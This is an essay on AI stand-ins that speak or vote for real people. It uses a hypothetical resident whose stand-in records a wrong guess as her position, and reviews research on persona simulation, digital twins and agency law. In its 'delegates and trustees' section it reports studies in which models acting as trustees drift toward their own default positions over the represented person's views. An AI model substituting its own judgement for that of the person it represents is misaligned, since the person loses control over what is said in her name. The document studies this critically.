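# When an AI Stand-in's Guess Becomes a Person's Official Position

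## How an AI system comes to speak for a particular person

An AI stand-in is an AI system that states views or makes choices in the name of a particular real person, the represented person. Companies already use stand-ins to answer colleagues' questions, a public website has them debate on behalf of its users, and researchers have proposed letting them vote. Some of what a stand-in says repeats what the person said. The rest is guessing, which here means inferring what the person thinks from the information the system has about them. This causes problems when a guess is recorded as though the person had said it, and people or machines later rely on that record.

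In a hypothetical example, a housing association asks its residents' AI stand-ins what the residents think about evening concerts in the courtyard. Ruth, a 71-year-old retired sound engineer, lives in Flat 14. Her stand-in has only her age, her address and two emails she once wrote about maintenance. It guesses that she opposes the concerts, and the association records "Flat 14: opposes evening events". Ruth actually wants the concerts and objects only to the association's plan to lock the gate at nine. The stand-in had no information about her career, the one fact that might have suggested she would support them. Nothing in the entry shows that a machine inferred it, and "evening events" also includes film nights and bingo, which nobody had asked about.

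### Why people want stand-ins

The association could have asked Ruth. But institutions ask people about far more than they can attend to, and many never answer. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) report in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that when the fund manager Vanguard let investors in a pilot choose a policy for voting their shares, 2% of those eligible opted in. Someone with a small shareholding rarely has enough at stake to justify the hours it takes to read a company's voting papers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, traces representative democracy to the same shortage of time, since people cannot all be in the room for every decision. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together a random sample of the public to deliberate, ease the problem only a little because they are slow and expensive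 to convene and seat very few people, as Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) observe in *Habermolt*. At work, the difficulty is that the person with the answer may be away. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) point out in *From Role to Person* that a team no longer needs its expert in the building but still needs to be able to reach her.

People already have others decide for them, so it would also be unfair to compare AI stand-ins with a world in which everybody speaks for themselves. Fund managers vote the shares of investors whose wishes they barely know. Relatives decide for patients who can no longer decide, and *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these surrogates judge patients' preferences inaccurately. Without stand-ins, Ruth's association might have heard only from a few residents with strong feelings and free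 evenings, perhaps not including Ruth.

### How developers build a stand-in

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives, which is called the prompt. Such a model has no information about Ruth, so somebody has to provide it. There are four usual ways to do this, and working systems combine them.

The simplest way to have an AI system speak for a particular person is to describe her in the prompt. The template in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a study of how language models vote on people's behalf, contains a written profile of someone voting on a policy proposal, some instructions, and a request for a reason and a Yes or No vote. The format has no option for saying that the profile does not settle the question. The study also asked models whether they would support the proposals when the prompt described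 no voter, and they still voted.

Fulay and colleagues describe the system as a function that estimates P(yes | *x*, *p*), the probability that a shareholder would approve proposal *p* given *x*, everything the system holds on that shareholder's preferences. When personal information enters only through the prompt, the function is the same for every shareholder, so two people with the same *x* get the same estimate even if their actual views differ. Ruth's *x* consists of her age, her address and two emails about maintenance. The model would probably also predict a no vote on the concerts from a neighbour of her age whose emails were equally uninformative.

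The way a fund combines the model's estimates can also change the result. In their scheme, the fund may first round each investor's estimate to a yes or no. It then weights each one by the investor's share of the money and adds them up. Suppose one investor holds three quarters of a fund and the model gives her a 0.6 chance of approving, while another holds the remaining quarter and gets 0.2. Without rounding, the weighted sum is 0.5, an even split. Rounding first raises support to 0.75 and turns a weak guess about the larger investor into a yes in her name.

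A stand-in can instead use a memory, which is text that the system stores about a person and reads again in later sessions. Habermolt, the public deliberation website that Low and colleagues built and studied, works this way. An AI agent interviews the user and writes what it selects from the conversation into a free-text document. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those for which it rates its memory as sufficient. It then writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements competing to become the group's consensus. The user need not be present or even know that the debate exists. Because the agent uses the same document in every debate, any edit the user makes to it, or any mistake in it, can affect what the agent does in all of them.

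With retrieval, the system searches a store of documents or old entries for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes a workplace twin that draws on the SharePoint sites and Teams channels its owner can open, and labels its replies to colleagues as coming from the agent. Andersson and Elmqvist doubt that such a label is enough. A colleague also needs to know whether the agent is relaying something the person wrote or constructing a view the person never expressed. If the agent is relaying something, the colleague can check the original document. In Ruth's case, a search would find two emails about maintenance, but the model could still write a fluent paragraph about concerts.

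The remaining method is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself by training it further on examples of what the person has said or chosen. Fulay and colleagues expect it to predict better than prompting but warn that it may generalise worse, so a model trained only on an investor's votes on environmental and social questions may fail on others. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees. People often use "trained" loosely, so he may have used any of these methods. His case differs from Ruth's because there was more material in his own words and he chose it himself.

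Few people leave such an archive. When a system lacks enough data on a person, it may fall back on a model of similar people. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, give the example of a clinic that lacks data on a patient, Diego, and substitutes "patients like Diego". This does little harm as long as everyone remembers the substitution. If the clinic treats the output as Diego's own view, it is relying on a stereotyped guess, which is based on beliefs about a person's group rather than evidence about the person. The guess about Ruth looks stereotyped in this sense, since the system had little to go on besides her age.

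### What is in use and what people have proposed

Workplaces have gone furthest in letting an AI system speak for a particular person. Microsoft reports that in early experiments DigitalMe handled 158 questions in one 60-minute session and answered around 90% of questions satisfactorily, and that the company saved every question and answer for reuse. If these figures all describe that session, about sixteen unsatisfactory answers were saved, unless someone removed them. DigitalMe can flag gaps in its knowledge for its owner to fill. Most of what it handles is probably information about the work, where mistakes are easier to spot than mistakes about someone's opinions. It does not yet remember its owner's working style, but this is planned.

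Other firms let their twins do more. HCAMag's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* describes Bloor Research, which offers a twin to every new employee and used one to cover a maternity leave instead of hiring a temp. SiliconANGLE reported in October 2025 that the start-up Viven says its twins can make decisions for absent staff. This vendor claim conflicts with Andersson and Elmqvist's view that a stand-in should never commit the person to anything. Hiring may come next. Stoller (2026), in *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin*, reports that Eightfold AI's chief executive wants to change the recruiter's first screening interview.

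It is less clear how far any of these systems reproduces a person's judgement, rather than just their files. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out office and professional work, still treats this as an open research question. It gives the hypothetical example of two analysts who weigh uncertainty differently and so recommend different forecasts for the same report. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, so a manager who checks only the quality of the work would not notice if an AI system standing in for one analyst recommended the other's forecast.

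Deliberation platforms are also in use on a small scale. By May 2026, Habermolt had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. It is the system here most like Ruth's housing association, though it at least builds its memory by interviewing the user.

Voting shares through a personal AI stand-in is still a proposal. The system that Fulay and colleagues put forward in 2025 would learn each investor's preferences, vote accordingly and explain its votes, and the investor could correct it. Institutional investors already use AI on shareholder votes, but to apply their own policies, not to represent a particular investor. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI and the Future of Proxy Research* (2026) describes teams that receive "For", "Against" or "Refer" within minutes of a company announcing a meeting. Even for this use, an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission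 warned in January 2026 against letting AI that can carry out its own recommendations replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical political proxy that would not need to consult a voter whose past behaviour clearly indicated a position, and would ask when it could not tell. Two maintenance emails should not count as a clear indication, but a given system might not recognise that.

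Tools that predict patients' wishes are also at the proposal stage, and Weissglass and colleagues discussed them as recent proposals in April 2026. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2025 proof of concept, tested three models on whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three predicted this better than the people's own partners did.

### From one guess to a lasting error

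The failure in Ruth's case has five stages. First, the stand-in guesses her view. Second, the guess is stored as a record that later readers treat as her position. Third, others reuse the record. The association might plan film nights for the autumn, find Flat 14 already listed as opposed, and not ask again. The fourth stage is correction, which may never happen because Ruth has to learn that the record exists, find whoever keeps it and persuade them that it is wrong. The fifth is the effect on Ruth herself. She may begin to wonder whether she did have doubts about the concerts, or she may stop answering the association's letters because the stand-in already answers for her.

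A wrong answer lasts only if somebody stores it without marking it as a guess, a later reader consults the entry instead of Ruth, and nobody corrects it in the meantime. If the association had counted Ruth as opposed, settled the matter of the concerts and thrown the tally away, she would have lost her say on that one question, but the next survey would not have been affected. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent's memory should tie each item to a person, a role, a source and the period when it applies. If Ruth's entry had read "inferred by software from age and two emails, this spring", it would still have been wrong, but few people would have planned an autumn programme around it.

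Storing a guess also changes the evidence for the next one. Ruth's *x* used to hold an age, an address and two emails. Now it also holds what looks like her own statement about evening events, and any sensible reader of the file, human or machine, would give that more weight than all the rest. A better model wouldn't prevent the error, because it would read the false entry correctly and answer the film-night question with more confidence than before. The same mechanism would have served Ruth well if the file had held her real view, including the part about the gate, which is why developers want memory.

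Bonagiri and colleagues argue that the harm can begin before any decision is made, when people trust a model's claim about someone's mind and start to act on it. On that view, Ruth has a grievance as soon as the association relies on the entry, even if the concerts go ahead.

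## Why the stand-in's guess is often a group stereotype

Ruth's stand-in had to answer without any evidence about her taste in music or her tolerance for noise. The prompt described a 71-year-old living in a block of flats and asked about evening concerts, so the most likely continuation depended on what the training text contained about older residents and noise at night. If the prompt had mentioned her career as a sound engineer, quite different parts of that text would have been relevant.

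Guessing from the group can be reasonable. Suppose 70 of every 100 residents of Ruth's age oppose evening concerts. If a stand-in knows nothing else about a resident, "opposes" is the best guess and will be right 70 times out of 100. But if a hundred stand-ins all follow this rule, they will report a hundred objectors, including the 30 people who would have welcomed the concerts. The model's picture of the group is often inaccurate, but this happens even when it is accurate.

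### What models learn about groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, described two separate errors. One, misportrayal, occurs when a model told to answer as a member of a group produces something closer to what outsiders think of the group than to what members say about themselves. They trace this to the training text, because people rarely state their identity when they write. A model can't learn about blind people from a blind man's kettle review if the review doesn't say he is blind. When a text does mention "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted.

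The other error is flattening, or making the members of a group sound more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues argue that training causes this by rewarding a model for producing the more likely text, at the expense of the views of smaller subgroups. This argument is weaker than the one about outsiders, because a model that met its training objective perfectly would reproduce the whole spread of views in its training text, including rare ones. Some of the flattening probably comes from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general-purpose post-training makes flattening worse.

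To test for both errors, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their answers with those of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers used six measures of similarity to check which set of human answers the models' text resembled more.

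When models were asked what life is like for a group in America, their versions of White people were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure. The same was true in 18 combinations for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the error largely disappeared for White people but appeared for women and Generation Z. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers found no misportrayal in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

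Flattening was far more general, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, a hundred responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to fall into only three. Turning up the models' randomness did not solve this, because GPT-4 started producing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues do not single out baby boomers, Ruth's generation, as a misportrayed group, so flattening is the more likely error in her case.

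### Whether newer models do better

Those models date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues expected the problem to persist in later models as long as developers kept training them the same way. Tests from 2026 mostly support this when the model receives only a demographic profile. These tests simulate survey respondents, but a stand-in with little information about the person it represents is in the same position.

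*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the table gave the right answer for 58.9% of individuals. None of the models beat it, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came close. On questions about values from 63 countries, every model did worse than the table by at least 11 percentage points. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) ran more than 70,000 comparisons with two open models and found no clear overall gain from describing the respondent. Adding a profile barely changed most answers, and it made answers worse mainly on a few questions and for under-represented subgroups.

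Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group accounts for. Among real Americans, political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the models' answers the figure reached about 67%. They present this exaggeration as the opposite of flattening, because it makes groups look more different from one another. In the sense used here, though, the two go together. The share of variation that a group explains is

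*variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)*.

Suppose that among real people the variance is 10 units between groups and 90 within them, so group membership explains 10% of the total. If a model doubles the gap between groups and halves the spread within each, the between-group variance rises to 40 and the within-group variance falls to 22.5, because variance depends on squared distances. Group membership then explains 64% of the total.

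Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found both changes at once. Across three models and three American surveys, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it does in real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest commercial model they tried, was the most extreme. It more than doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans and shrank the spread within each party to 41% of its real size. However, they tested it on only one survey, at a low reasoning setting, and had it answer all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers too consistent.

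To fix this, Bang and colleagues give each simulated person a few stable quirks, drawn at random, such as being more liberal than their party on taxes. The simulated public then looks more like a real one, but the researchers state clearly that the simulated people do not match individual respondents. The method is no use for a stand-in, because a randomly assigned fondness for concerts would make Ruth's building look more varied, but the association would learn nothing about Ruth.

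### Whether more data about the person is enough

The natural fix is to give the stand-in more information about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale at Columbia University in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each digital twin was a language model, GPT-4.1, given one real person's answers to more than 500 questions in its prompt. The questions covered personality, economic preferences, reasoning and background, and people took nearly two and a half hours on average to answer them.

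The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people, and each person's twin answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. The researchers registered the outcomes and main performance measures in advance so that they could not pick the ones with favourable results afterwards. For comparison, they also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, tested it with no information about the person, and generated random answers.

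| What the answer was based on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The stand-in was not significantly more accurate with the full profile than with the 14 demographic facts. Its accuracy with the full profile was only 0.014 higher than with no information about the person.

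Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's length. Suppose Ruth would rate the concerts 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, mildly in favour, and her twin predicts 3, mildly against. They are 2 points apart on a scale 6 points long, so the accuracy is 1 − 2/6, or 0.667, even though the twin put her on the wrong side of the question. If people's real answers were spread evenly from 1 to 7, a program that answered 4 for everybody would score 0.714. The twins' average of 0.748 means an average error of about 1.5 points on such a scale, which is easily enough to turn support into opposition when someone reduces the answer to yes or no.

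The full profile did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built on demographics predict 3 for both, while twins with the full profile predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but the full-profile twins put the two people in the right order. That helps a company decide whom to contact first, but does little for a person whose twin's answer is treated as her opinion. Even for ranking people, 0.197 is a weak correlation, and it was lower still on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable.

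Peng and colleagues measured the average distance between sets of answers, with every scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The answers of twins given the full profile were 0.132 away from those of twins given only demographics, 0.175 from those of the model given no personal information, and 0.252 from those of the people themselves. They conclude that the twins leaned on demographics and made little use of the rest. The flat accuracy figures are better evidence for this than the distances, which are not conclusive on their own. People's answers were more scattered than the twins' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and answers that stay near the middle of a scale tend to be close to one another.

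The profiles may also contain less useful information than their length suggests. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, an advantage the twins did not have. The full profile barely improved this model's accuracy either, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people to learn from. It seems that 500 answers about other things are often little help in predicting what someone thinks on a new question. A long file on Ruth could therefore still leave her stand-in making a stereotyped guess, and anyone who saw the file's length would be more inclined to trust that guess.

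The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, a pattern that Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Not all of the errors were stereotypes. For example, twins accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their human counterparts did, which looks more like a leaning of the underlying model than a belief about any group. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off still gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232.

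### Evidence that stand-ins can do better

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported a more hopeful result in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey as that person. In the 2024 version of the study, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) compares this with about 70% for simulations given only demographics, and treats the 15-point difference as what the interview adds to the stereotype.

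Dividing a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, because nobody can predict a person's answers more reliably than the person repeats them, but it also makes weak methods look strong. In the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Simulations matched 60.4% of answers when based on demographics, 69.4% when based on the interview, and 72.8% when based on the interview plus survey answers. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%, which is already 75% of people's own consistency. So the demographic profile added almost nothing to the most common answer, while the interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency. They also roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured, including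 the narrowed spread of answers and the exaggerated link between ideology and everything else. They made no improvement in games played for real money.

Rich information may have helped here, and hardly at all at Columbia, because the new questions were closer to the information already collected. Park and colleagues removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview or with one another, but someone who has talked for two hours about family, work and politics has still given many hints about how they would answer a survey on those subjects. The Columbia profiles consisted largely of personality, reasoning and economic tests, while the new studies asked about subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and storytelling. The interview format is probably not the reason, since survey answers alone did just as well as interviews alone, at 69.3%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which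 built twins from German household survey data, found that the benefit depends on the question. Going from basic demographics to the full data raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on hard questions but by only 2.2 on easy ones, where demographics were already enough. Its best twins scored 0.788 against Columbia's 0.748, although the two sets of questions are too different for a direct comparison.

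The studies also measured success differently. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team originally calculated correlation across questions for each person, and got a much higher figure than the Columbia study, which calculated it across people for each question. Suppose the housing association asks residents to rate four proposals from 1 to 7: mending the lift, cleaning the stairs weekly, raising the service charge and closing the bike shed. Ruth answers 7, 5, 2 and 2. Every stand-in in the building answers 6, 6, 2 and 1, because most tenants like working lifts and dislike paying more. Across the four questions, the stand-in's answers have a correlation of 0.93 with Ruth's, although they reflect only which proposals are popular and nothing particular to Ruth. When correlation is calculated across residents for a single question, the stand-ins get no credit, because their identical answers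 cannot distinguish one resident from another.

Stand-ins can therefore show a high correlation across questions even when flattening is complete. A high correlation across people rules out complete flattening, but every individual answer can still be wrong, as the example of the two people who felt a lack of control showed. When a stand-in answers a single question in someone's name, that one answer needs to be right, and neither correlation measures this directly. Park's raw match rate comes closer, especially on questions that divide people.

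Fine-tuned models provide further evidence that a stand-in can do better than a group stereotype. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) includes work first published in 2024 that used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half. Llama 2 was right about 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In most comparisons, the models also did better than a rule that assigned each volunteer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate's programme, which such a rule cannot do.

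This is a real improvement on party stereotypes, and the models learned from what Brazilians had actually chosen, not from what other people had written about them. But for the volunteers whose choices they predicted, the models had only a profile with details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, so two people with the same profile would have received the same predictions. A group-based guess can therefore be right most of the time, which makes it more tempting to store one as the person's own view. The predictions were still wrong for about a quarter of choices or more, and more often for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one. Park and colleagues tried fine-tuning a model on each kind of information. It matched 75.2% of people's responses when trained with interviews and survey answers,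 and 62.2% when trained with demographics, so most of the gain came from what people had said about themselves.

### When the person's own words do not settle it

All of this assumes that a model will use what a person tells it about herself. As a simple test of this, *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) examined whether a model keeps using a user's stated identity when the conversation turns to topics that people associate with a different group. For example, a man might introduce himself as a man and then ask about clothing design. The researchers generated 14,000 artificial conversations covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status, and ran them through three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to see which group that activity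 pointed to. They also asked the models questions such as which books represent people from the user's background.

When users gave no identity, stereotypical topics were often enough for the models to infer one. After conversations full of foods and hobbies that people associate with Asians, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. Stating an identity at the start weakened this effect, but Gemma remained susceptible for most groups. For white users, non-binary users and anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe identified the stereotyped group more often than the one the user had named. Errors with Llama and OLMo mainly involved gender. For some users, Llama's internal state indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

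Much of this did not show in the models' answers. When a user asked directly, "What is my gender?", the models generally did not name the stereotyped group. In answers to indirect questions, only Gemma mentioned it consistently more often, and only for gender, with an increase of 8 to 26 percentage points. A person who asks her stand-in what it knows about her could therefore get a reassuring answer while the stereotype still affects what it writes. These are small models, and a larger one may keep better track of what a user has said. The conversations were also artificial, with stereotypes drawn largely from American sources.

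A model can also infer a group label from a person's opinions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, stored four opinions in ChatGPT, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. In new chats they asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers to the user with conservative opinions mentioned the economy and local matters more, and those to the user with liberal opinions mentioned democracy and global matters more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study used three accounts and relied on the researchers' own reading of the answers. But it does show how a person's real opinions could lead to a stereotyped guess, if the model infers a political side from them and then attributes to the person another opinion typical of that side, which they never gave.

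In both experiments the model was replying to the user, not speaking for her, but a stand-in that interviews its user, as Habermolt's does, works from the same sort of conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by adjusting a model's internal activity while it ran. Pushing it towards the identity the user had stated worked well. Pushing it towards having no information about the user did not work well, and its answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. On this evidence, it is easier to make a model stick to what a user has said about herself than to stop it from guessing what she has left out.

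## When a stand-in's statement counts as the person's own

Suppose Ruth had signed up for her stand-in and ticked a box that let it "respond to residents' consultations on my behalf", and that a page on the association's website listed every answer it gave. The association could then defend its entry for Flat 14 by arguing that the answer is Ruth's because she let the stand-in answer for her. It would not have to claim that the guess was accurate.

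### Speaking about, for and as a person

A neighbour who tells the association that Ruth probably won't like the concerts is speaking about her. A friend whom Ruth sends to the residents' meeting to cast her vote is speaking for her. Anyone who writes an email signed "Ruth" is speaking as her. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, Maya, a designer with an AI twin, might sign a message herself, approve one the twin drafted, or let the twin send one under its own label. All three messages could contain the same words, but the recipient has different grounds for relying on each.

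The neighbour offers evidence of what Ruth prefers, which the association can weigh against other evidence or ignore. The friend has the authority to vote for Ruth, so the vote counts as hers even if the friend misjudged her. The neighbour may well know her better, but being good at predicting Ruth's vote doesn't give anyone the right to cast it.

Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A full proxy both stands for a person (refers to them) and stands in for them (can act in their place). The word "cup" only stands for a cup, since nobody can drink from it. Someone who keeps your place in a queue only stands in for you, and you are not responsible for what they do there. Only a full proxy's actions count as the person's own. Sweeney adds that proxy status depends partly on what other people recognise, so it can change without anyone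 deciding to change it. An association that first used the stand-in's answers as hints could slip into treating them as Ruth's votes.

Technical work on stand-ins mostly concerns how closely they match people. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative by its effect on the outcome. They call whatever turns people's contributions into a decision, such as a ballot or a mediated discussion, a mechanism. They argue that copying a person exactly is too strict a test, because a ballot ignores her turns of phrase. Comparing single replies is also too lenient, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion. Instead, they measure how far stand-ins fall short by

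*the largest gap, across all the mechanisms considered, between the expected payoffs when the people take part and when the stand-ins do*.

A stand-in can pass this test for one mechanism and fail it for another. Suppose the association puts the concerts and the nine o'clock gate to a single vote. Ruth would vote no because of the gate, while her stand-in votes no because it predicts that she would dislike the noise. The votes match, so the stand-in represents her perfectly on that ballot. But if the association then files "opposes evening events" and uses that entry to decide whether she would support film nights, the stand-in's mistake about her reason produces a wrong answer. The definition also doesn't require permission, so a stand-in that Ruth has never heard of could satisfy it.

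### What the law of agency requires

Agency law covers when one person's act binds another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. The rules therefore apply to stand-ins only by analogy.

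An agent has actual authority to act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that she wants it to do so. Apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, and that belief must trace back to something the principal said or did. Suppose Ruth's settings restrict her stand-in to questions about repairs, but she once told the association, "My assistant answers for me." The stand-in has no actual authority to answer questions about concerts but may have apparent authority. If the association had heard this only from the software company, its belief would not trace back to Ruth, and the case for apparent authority would be much weaker.

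Ratification is a person's later acceptance of something done in their name without authority. The law then treats the act as though the person had authorised it from the start. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that ratifying an act takes more specific consent than granting ordinary authority does. A principal can authorise an agent in very general terms without approving each deal, but to ratify an act, she must know all the material facts and her consent must identify that act.

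DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter, illustrates this with a Colorado case from 2008. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court declined to find ratification without further investigation of the facts, because nothing the client had signed suggested that accepting the payment would ratify the settlement. By the same reasoning, if Ruth thanked the association for "taking residents' views into account" without knowing about her entry, she would not have ratified it.

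### Following a person's wishes or judging her interests

A properly authorised stand-in could decide as the person would or rely on its own judgement of what is best. Political theorists call a representative who takes the first approach a delegate and one who takes the second a trustee. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would betray them.

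*From Delegates to Trustees* compared language models in the two roles. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, then asked four models to vote for each of them on various policies. As delegates, the models predicted the person's vote. As trustees, they scored how well a yes and a no would serve the person over different periods. One version of the trustee combined the scores as

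*U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score*,

where the researchers set α between 0 and 1, and the vote with the higher *U* won. Suppose a model gives Ruth's yes to the concerts 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and her no 60 and 50. With α at 0.8, no wins by 58 to 46. With α at 0.4, yes wins by 58 to 54. The model's estimates are the same in both cases, and Ruth's vote depends on a number that somebody else chose.

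On questions that divide experts, trustees that favoured the long term moved towards the model's default, the position it supported when the prompt described no voter. GPT-4o agreed with its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee, while Claude Sonnet's agreement rose from 57% to 72%. Across the models, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles changed most, with agreement rising from 19% to 62%, while agreement for Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%. Votes cast on behalf of people on low incomes also moved much more than those for people on high incomes.

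The study also covered five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. On these topics, three of the four models moved towards the experts' position when they acted as trustees. Every model's default already matched that position, which weakens this evidence for trustees. The models may have judged the voters' interests well, or they may have moved towards their defaults, as they did on other topics. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether either kind of vote was acceptable.

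A trustee's vote is meant to serve the person's interests, not to report what she thinks. Ruth might reasonably want a stand-in that weighs her long-term interests, as many people want a financial adviser to do. But if it votes against concerts on the grounds that she needs more sleep, the association doesn't learn whether she wants the concerts.

### The argument that the answer is hers

The association's argument has three premises:

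1. Ruth authorised the stand-in to answer for her.
2. Its answer about the concerts fell within that authority.
3. She could review the answer and did not object.

It concludes that the answer is her position.

Ruth ticked the box, and the law accepts general consent for many purposes. But she may have thought she was only letting the stand-in pass on what she had told it, not work out what she would think about new questions. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that consent to the use of one's data is not consent to being modelled, and they recommend separate permissions for collecting data, modelling a person, running simulations and acting in the person's name. Diego, their hypothetical patient, might let a clinic use his records without realising that it will simulate how he would react to different treatments.

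More careful authorisation does help. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a political scientist describes building a delegate by working out his views on corporate governance with Claude, then giving it a divisive shareholder proposal about human rights and Microsoft's AI. It recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given, but this was one proposal and only he judged the match. He also built a second system to imitate the proxy adviser ISS. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals, but small changes to the wording of the instructions noticeably changed how often it agreed. A person who approves a set of instructions is therefore unlikely to know which votes they will produce. He warns people not to assume that a delegate shares their values just because they have told it to vote for them.

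The premise about scope holds for the answer about concerts, since a consultation about concerts is plainly a residents' consultation. It does not cover the opposition to "evening events" that the association recorded, because no consultation had asked about those. Even if Ruth had authorised the answer, she had not authorised the association to widen it.

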